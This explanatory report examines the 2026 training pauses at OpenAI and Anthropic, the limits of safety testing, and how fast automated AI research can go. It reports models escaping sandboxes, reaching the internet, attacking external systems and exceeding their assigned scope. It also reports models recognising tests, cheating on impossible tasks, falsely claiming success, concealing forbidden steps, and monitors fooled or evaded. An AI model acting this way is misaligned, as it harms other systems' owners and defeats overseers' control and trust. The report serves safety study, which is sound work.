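Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it completes a task. An environment is the simulated setting and task in which the model practices.

### OpenAI's summer repairs

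Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have hacking ability rated "Critical" under its safety policy, and tightened the rules for Astra again. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

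OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company did not answer questions about when the halt had begun, according to Shepparton News.

OpenAI made two main repairs. It strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, so that a breach at one point would not by itself give a model internet access. It also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run that used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. When one of the most serious alerts occurs, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, so the extra computing demand continues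 after OpenAI's pause in work.

The halt also interrupted safety research that depended on the same systems, and OpenAI moved that work to the new environments first. Cotra's plan to redirect AI labor to safety would likewise require a company to have somewhere secure to run its AI systems.

OpenAI restarted the large run once its new requirements were in place. The most specific evidence it published came four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its staff had built simulations that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI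 Companies* that models are also getting better at recognizing tests and behaving differently in them.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

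This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet by using mistakes in OpenAI's own services and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these, improved its shutdown system and blocked internet access from the training environment.

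OpenAI justified restarting by saying that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing, a statement also quoted in The Tribune. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitors would notice only after a model had got out. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

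OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the new version did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out staying within scope as an improvement in the original Astra.

### Anthropic's repairs before and after July

Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff came before the July discoveries. In early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

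That month Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. To test the effect of such flaws, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause this kind of behavior, but not that it caused the July incidents.

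The spring work did not cover the tests run with outside partners, where the intrusions took place. Anthropic stopped all its tests of hacking ability on 23 July, the day its review began. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and asked its partners to check that theirs were sealed before each evaluation.

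Before restarting, Anthropic searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software. It found misconfigurations that models had used, and was still fixing them on 31 August. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until someone could review them or a better monitor was ready.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January. It widened its search from 141,000 records to about 481 million and found no others as serious. It could not identify a single root cause.

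### Who decided to restart

Both companies decided for themselves when to resume. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make such decisions. METR and Redwood could investigate and publish, but they had no power to keep a training run paused. By contrast, the Surgeon General suspended polio vaccination in 1955, and the outside experts at Macondo advised officials who could overrule BP.

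The staff who make these decisions also see very little of the evidence directly. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and that people read about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarize the rest. This is a problem if the monitors can be fooled. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the July incidents, one type missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably.

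OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always planned to act if capabilities outpaced safety. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, and in August it said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But it supported an industry-wide pace that outsiders could verify.

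### What a longer pause might buy

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a much longer delay. His model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

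hazard rate = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause reduces *v* to zero, which removes the danger from new steps but not the danger of operating the current model. Its main benefit is that it gives researchers time to increase *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous.

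The hazard from all the months adds up to a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan starts from a 75 percent probability at full speed, or an *H* of 1.386. He assumes that each month of safety research, at its usual share of computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year's pause at the start then reduces the later hazard to 1.386 × 0.356, or 0.493. The current model, which keeps running during the pause, adds 0.018. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

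The same formula gives the probability for shorter pauses. The last column assumes that safety research is only half as productive.

| Length of pause | Probability of catastrophe | With half the productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 74% |
| 3 months | 66% | 71% |
| 6 months | 57% | 66% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% |

A two-week pause would reduce the probability by less than two percentage points. By this estimate, pauses as short as those of 2026 are useful for fixing specific faults but do little to reduce the overall danger.

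The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 8.3 percent so that a year's pause would produce the 40 percent. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year of safety work would reduce the danger that much. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan also notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower, with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from 10 percent, the same pause would reduce the probability to about 4 percent.

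The 12-month limit is another judgment by the AI Futures Project, which estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped advancing. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to stay within this limit and to hold the hazard below a ceiling of roughly 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the combined ceiling. Bringing the hazard below that ceiling would take at least 17 months even if all computing power went to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

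A company does much better than with an ordinary pause if it spends the whole first year on safety and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed. But the company would serve no customers for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any company accepting that voluntarily.

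These results also hold only if lessons from one model keep protecting its successors. GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt this, since it reportedly failed on the quality OpenAI had just improved in the previous version.

### What the weeks achieved

A few weeks were enough to find past intrusions, strengthen sandboxes and build monitors, but not to explain why the models had behaved as they did or to stop the behavior. Anthropic identified its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. When it recreated its most serious incident as a test, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time. The summer pauses don't account for all of that improvement, because Anthropic had already overhauled its training environments in the spring.

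OpenAI's September incident shows that the August repairs had left at least one way out, and that the evidence for restarting had not revealed it. After the July attack, OpenAI had written that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." In September the alert was fast enough, but the shutdown took five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed its staff.

The August work may have helped despite the recurrence. In July the agents' attack lasted for days, while in September monitoring caught the model within minutes and OpenAI contained the incident. Two incidents in three months do not show that escapes were becoming more common, because by September OpenAI was watching far more of its models' activity and would have noticed more escapes.

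It is also unclear whether a longer pause in August would have prevented the escape. The September pause was three days shorter, but before restarting, OpenAI set its own agents to attack the system and found serious flaws it had previously missed.

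## How the AI safety problem differs from the historical problems

The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed break-ins that investigators could date. An AI safety window might open without such an event, one of several ways it would differ from past crash programs. How useful those programs are as a guide depends on which of the conditions behind their success would still hold.

### Noticing that the window has opened

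BP knew almost at once that the Macondo well had blown out, and Bletchley Park knew the day it lost the U-boat key. AI companies, by contrast, automate their research gradually and use new systems internally before selling them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

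A company with a large lead might also choose to keep quiet about it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it could sell products only slightly better than its competitors' and keep its best systems for its own research. Companies publish benchmark scores (results on standard tests) when they release a model, so those scores would not reveal the gap. She would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months. She also wants to know how much of a company's new code AI systems both write and review, because having people approve everything limits the speed of research. She thinks benchmarks alone won't persuade anyone to sound an alarm, since models soon reach the top score. If a company found that it was making discoveries faster than before, that would be a clear signal, but it would come late.

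Cotra would rather have companies publish these figures than report them only to a government. An agency with ten or fifty people would struggle to interpret them quickly, and researchers are still working out which figures matter. She also doubts that a few officials could persuade a whole society to act. Her example is President Biden's poor debate performance in 2024, after which weeks of public argument led him to leave the race. A small group entrusted with that decision could hardly have achieved the same result. She thinks a well-known skeptic who examined the data and changed his mind would also help persuade people. Leaks from company staff would not be enough, because officials can't base major decisions on rumors.

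The Macondo response supports her point about outside analysis, because the government's scientists got little of BP's data unless they knew to ask for it.

Companies have understandable objections to reporting. If one reports fast progress, rivals will try to copy it, and if it reports slow progress, investors may lose heart. Reports of misbehaving models are embarrassing. Wiblin pointed out that governments already demand commercially sensitive information for other purposes, and that companies might share more with specialists who could keep it secret. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies confidentially report several figures, including how they divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert their research. They suggest governments might collect these as industry-wide totals. Cotra had also considered totals,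 but there are so few leading companies that people could guess the individual figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for research on how to summarize and share test results while protecting private information.

Cotra accepts that reporting to governments is better than reporting to nobody, and companies could report to both governments and the public. A few published numbers would be enough to show whether research was speeding up, and auditors could see the details. If all the reporting were confidential, the public would depend on officials to raise the alarm, and those officials could not show their evidence. A stop rule for the window would also need agreed numbers, since people have to know which observation triggers it.

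### Why good behavior under test is weak evidence

Bletchley's clerks knew they had the right key when they saw readable German. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why alignment researchers have no equivalent check. They want to know whether a very capable system will behave well when it could do serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position to find out. Instead, they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how far this evidence applies to the system they are worried about.

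Like AI safety researchers, the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere couldn't run the decisive test, but they could calculate a margin of safety from theory. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no one has yet developed a theory that reliably predicts how an AI system's training carries over to new situations.

Models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes good results even less informative. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real situations but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a fraction *a* of the tests, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *a*))ⁿ.

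| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance of passing all of 500 tests | Chance of passing all of 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In 1955, laboratories could improve their chances of finding live polio virus by testing more vaccine, because the samples they tested were as likely to contain the virus as the doses people received. Extra tests help much less when an AI model can distinguish most tests from real use, because it may behave differently when tested. Researchers would gain more from making the tests realistic.

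In company reports from 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they knew that any claim of success was false. Someone who asks an AI system to solve an open problem in alignment won't know in advance whether a claim of success is false.

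Evidence from separate papers is also hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose each paper would wrongly clear a scheming system half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption and would clear any system, the chance that they all clear a scheming one is about 10 percent, a hundred times higher.

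### What cheap experiments can replace

AI researchers can repeat a failed experiment more easily than the physicists at Los Alamos could. They can retrain a small model in half an hour, whereas a failed Trinity test would have used up a bomb's worth of plutonium.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes and get a score from a separate program that kept the test questions hidden. At about $4 an hour per agent, the AI labor for each fault cost at most $960, excluding the chips used for training.

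The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had not been trying to pass, and also worked on larger models. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also had ideas from experienced human researchers, and the best AI method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

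These experiments worked because other researchers had already built good tests for the ten faults. When the agents worked from only one test, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Bowkis and colleagues add that people can reliably try out alignment methods only on systems weaker than humans, which often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. Such experiments therefore give researchers a usable success test for known faults in present models, but not for a future system that is better at hiding its faults.

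### When the thing under study can react

Plutonium's properties were an unpleasant surprise to the scientists at Los Alamos, but the metal behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. A misaligned AI system, one with goals its makers did not intend, might hide those goals from researchers.

Enigma is the closest historical parallel, because German officials could change the machine and sometimes did. But they could not make a wrong key produce readable German, so codebreakers could still tell when they had found the right one. Britain also kept the Germans from learning that Enigma had been broken. Keeping a test secret from an AI system may be harder. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system working as a researcher stores a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

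The problem gets worse if AI systems also do the research. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that misalignment mattered mainly for alignment research, which a misaligned system might sabotage. She replied that such a system could have reasons to do other protective work badly too. For example, if it wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon, it would not want to help them defend against one.

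Klaus Fuchs spied on Los Alamos, but his work for the laboratory was sound. A misaligned AI doing research could spoil the work itself, and thousands of copies of the same model might all do so in the same way.

AI research can go wrong even without sabotage. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Physicists eventually gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" because later experiments contradicted it, but in alignment, people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

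Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and others concealed a forbidden step. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating the researchers detected.

There are some grounds for optimism. AI systems that do research leave detailed records, and companies can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. A company can also tell a model to sabotage a practice project and count how often its monitors notice. The monitors can fail this test without causing a disaster, though it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage on its own. Cotra is fairly optimistic about control techniques, which aim to get useful work from AI systems that people don't fully trust. But she sees a dilemma, because checking everything slows the work and checking too little could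 give the systems the power to take over.

### Who decides what the AI systems work on

The US government paid for the atomic bomb, and General Groves could send people and materials wherever the project needed them. Nobody has that authority over the AI companies, which compete with one another. Cotra thinks this is the most likely reason her plan would fail. A company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could still be more than its human safety staff, but it would be 0.1 percent of the total. At the time of her interview, companies were describing plans to use AI for safety without saying how much they would use.

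Wiblin suggested that the companies could sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected antitrust law to be an obstacle. If a government required it instead, officials would have to define safety research and find inspectors with enough technical knowledge to check compliance. She thinks large companies are bad at abrupt changes, so she would like them to increase the share steadily as their systems improve.

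The Covid-19 vaccine makers succeeded despite competing with each other, but they were all trying to sell the protection the government wanted. AI companies' safety research uses computing power that could go to their products or to building the next model. The pauses of 2026 show that these companies will sometimes give up weeks of progress for safety.

Governments could pay for the work. Among other measures, Chan and colleagues suggest prizes and advance purchase commitments like those in Operation Warp Speed. Regulators could tell whether a vaccine met their standard, but there is no comparable standard for an aligned AI system, so this kind of contract would better suit software patches or protective equipment.

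Charities and other outside groups could also buy AI labor, if companies were willing to sell it. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when the window opens, which would push them to keep selling. Later, one might pull ahead and keep its best systems to itself, or the price might rise beyond what outside groups can afford. Funders could protect themselves against high prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers.

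Even if companies redirected their AI systems, the systems might not be good at the new work. Chan and colleagues expect that AI research may be automated before most other work, partly because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Cotra worries about an extreme version of this, in which AI systems are excellent at AI research and poor at everything else, including safety research. People might know they had six months left but have no useful work to give the systems. The systems might then find a training method that suddenly produced a much more general and dangerous AI.

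She also gives reasons to doubt this will happen. Much safety research resembles ordinary AI research, and the people she knows who get large speedups from AI are safety researchers. Systems that are good at AI research could also help train AI in the skills it lacks. Chen and colleagues' results are evidence against the extreme version of the concern, since their agents made progress on safety problems using a general-purpose model. The concern is more serious for negotiation, policy and moral philosophy, which are further from what companies train their models to do.

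### The Missile Crisis in 31 hours

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show what a tenfold speed-up would do to decisions. In it, all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes.

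Acceleration is dangerous because some things, such as human thinking, don't speed up. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. In another version of the thought experiment, technology takes the full century to develop, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the time to think about the same decisions.

Kennedy's advisers needed about 60 hours to move from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade. If events had moved ten times faster but the advisers had deliberated at the same speed, the crisis would have ended about halfway through that discussion.

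Institutional procedures can delay urgent work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because regulators had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Physical work is slow too. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, by contrast, AI might speed up both attack and defense.

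AI advisers could help leaders decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a limit. Preparation may help more. Just as Kennedy's armed forces had plans ready, governments could write emergency plans and shorten notice periods before a window opens. Cotra thinks leaders would consider an idea such as a US–China treaty to slow AI only after years of discussion, so some of this preparation has to start early.

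The thought experiment probably overstates the pressure in the first months because it speeds up every technology at once, whereas a window driven by better software would change AI first. Experiments and supply chains could hold back other fields for some time, so the earliest decisions would mostly concern a few AI companies.

### Which conditions would hold

These ratings are judgments about an AI safety window as things stood in late 2026.

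| Condition | Historical case | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can tell when the emergency starts | Macondo | Partly met | Companies publish some figures, but much of the evidence stays inside them |
| Methods exist before the deadline | Enigma | Partly met | They work on known faults in present models; nobody has a proven method for superintelligence |
| A success test is quick and beyond dispute | Enigma | Unmet | A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently later |
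| Tests can fail without disaster | Los Alamos | Partly met | This is true for small models but not for a system able to take over |
| Several approaches can proceed at once | Los Alamos | Met | Researchers have several to try, though these may share a weakness |
| The object of study does not react | Los Alamos | Unmet | Some models recognize tests and adjust their behavior |
| People doing related work can share results | Los Alamos | Partly met | Researchers publish some safety work, but companies guard their methods |
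| One authority can direct the work | Manhattan Project | Unmet | Competing companies each decide for themselves |
| Money can reduce the remaining uncertainty | Warp Speed | Unknown | It buys more experiments, but these may not settle whether a future system is safe |
| Outside experts see the data, and officials can delay decisions | Macondo | Partly met | Reviewers have seen some data but can't keep a training run paused |
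| Plans are ready before the chance passes | Ebola and RECOVERY trials | Partly met | Companies have general plans to use AI for safety, but no firm commitments on how much |
| People know which failures their checks would catch | Polio vaccine | Unmet | Checks at OpenAI and Anthropic missed serious faults in 2026 |
| Someone must reconsider at a point set in advance | Swine flu, which lacked this | Partly met | Companies set thresholds but interpret and revise these themselves |
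| Leaders have time to change their minds | Missile Crisis | Unknown | It depends on how fast events move and how much governments prepare |

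## Whether AI researchers change what months can achieve

People did the thinking in every historical crash program, even at Bletchley Park, where the bombes only searched through possible Enigma settings. During an AI safety window, AI systems would do most of the research, and a company might run millions of them at once. If they could do years of work in a month, estimates based on the pace of past programs would be too low.

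### Counting the researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a company's chips can produce. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

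This assumes AI systems that match expert researchers, cost no more to run than today's, and use all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers.

Suppose a company employs 2,000 human researchers. Even 2 million AI researchers would outnumber them a thousand to one. If the work divided perfectly among them, the AI researchers would do 83 years of the company's current research in a month. But research doesn't divide perfectly, and new ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

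### Returns to research effort

Economists combine these two effects in a number called the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labor and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

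Chan and colleagues use an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as doublings have recently.

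| Doublings of software quality | Months since full automation | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17.2 | 11 times |

This calculation gives their tenfold speedup in about a year and a half. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months, software improves about as much as it would in 17 months at the starting pace. In the next five months, it makes about two more years of progress at that pace. By this calculation, a twelve-month window contains far less than decades of research. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first replace a few thousand people. That jump could be large, and nobody has measured it.

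The value of *r* is also uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas begin at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so in two of them the data also fit progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting paper authors, which is a rough substitute. Their data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from that growth. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, and including them would raise *r*.

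Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the feedback loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** Ideas get harder to find, and additional researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- **Computing power and data.** Researchers need chips for experiments and data for training.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** A few of these could hold up everything else.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more.

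Chan and colleagues find the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software alone probably can't produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments can predict what happens at large scale, software alone might. Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because an AI agent can change some code and quickly measure the effect. They have no direct evidence on how much the slow processes would matter.

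### Amdahl's law

A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's work inspired in 1967 gives the effect of a step that can't be hurried. Let *p* be the share of a job that can go faster, and *s* the number of times faster it goes. The whole job then speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that researchers spent 10 of the 335 days between the publication of the coronavirus genome and the first US vaccine authorization on thinking. This is a generous estimate, since Moderna designed its vaccine in two days. Then *p*, the fraction of the time spent on thinking, is about 0.03. If the thinking had gone 100 times faster, it would have taken a tenth of a day, and the vaccine would have arrived about 10 days sooner.

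If AI makes 80 percent of the work in a software project 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. The other 20 percent limits the speedup to five times, however fast AI makes the rest.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times overall | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
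| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

It may be possible to shorten the slow part, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. The vaccine makers shortened their trials by enrolling more people, and AI researchers might find other ways. They could also take on many more projects at once, even if each still had a minimum length.

People are increasingly the slowest part of the work at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends about 80 percent of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. Making Claude 100 times faster would shorten a session by only about a fifth, while removing the waits would make it five times faster. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gives companies a growing reason to hand the remaining human steps, which include safety checks, to AI, because each one they remove produces a bigger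 speedup than the last.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human work also grows with the amount of AI work. In his model, some fraction of the decisions in any task are new enough that a person has to make them, and people have to inspect some of the output. Twice as much research therefore needs twice as much human time. Suppose a million AI researchers each produce one result a week, and checking a result takes an hour. A thousand reviewers working 40 hours a week could check 4 percent of the results.

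Liang calls his model stylized and admits that its main result follows almost directly from its assumptions. He also names two developments that would undermine it: AI systems that learn during a task, which would need less instruction, and tests that a computer can run, which would replace much of the inspection.

### A limit on working in parallel

Even with no people involved, a million AI researchers might get in one another's way. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, a research organization, points out that in the usual models, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them,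 probably several times over.

He therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. In his model, useful research is limited by either the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them in parallel, whichever is scarcer.

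As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has 10 units of research labor and can use up to 100 at once. Every three months, its labor quadruples and the amount it can use doubles.

| Month | Labor available | Most it can use | Useful research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| 9 | 640 | 800 | 640 |
| 12 | 2,560 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 10,240 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

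For nine months the limit makes no difference, and anyone extrapolating from those months would expect too much from the next six.

The long-run effect depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in researchers, the usual models are right and progress explodes. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

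Trammell does not claim to know which case applies. He thinks researchers have historically been scarcer than ways to use them. He also expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

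Even with perfect coordination, researchers would still have to wait for training runs, because many of the computations in a run depend on earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they need faster chips or better methods to shorten each experiment.

### What researchers have measured

The best direct test of parallel work comes from mathematics. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For one theorem about finite groups, they compared agents working one after another with up to ten working at once. Both versions began with correct statements of everything the agents had to prove.

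Using ten agents in parallel instead of one cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a 4.2-fold speedup, and used 45.7 percent more tokens. Amdahl's law gives that speedup if about 15 percent of the work can't be split, in which case even unlimited agents would need about eight hours. This limit is plausible because the longest-running agent took 7.6 hours, but the estimate comes from a single theorem.

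The larger project also shows that AI can do years of work in months. In about seven months it produced machine-checked proofs of several major results, including the odd order theorem, which had taken a human team six years. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the human team also had to build much of the supporting library.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the proven theorem matches the one in the textbook. In a pilot test, agents translated ten textbook statements into Lean, and people judged six of the translations correct. When a second AI system reviewed each attempt and explained its mistakes, nine were correct. Alignment researchers have a harder version of this problem, since they often can't write down exactly what they want to prove.

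OpenAI has used far more agents at once. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it ran about 10,000 of them for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent would have had to run continuously for a century to work the same number of hours. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because proofs can be checked automatically and nobody has to wait for an experiment.

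Experiments on models take longer. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments, averaged about 1.6 hours per attempt (240 agent-hours divided by roughly 150 attempts). Training took half an hour of that. Even if the agents' own work had taken no time, each attempt could have been only about three times faster. The training runs were short because the models were small.

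The companies' own figures show how much work they have handed over. Pistillo and colleagues collected several of these self-reported numbers:

- Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of November 2026.
- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.
- OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, as of November.

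These figures measure activity, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. One example, from a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, is a company whose staff spend half their time on work other than coding. If the company can't do without that work, even instant coding can only double its output.

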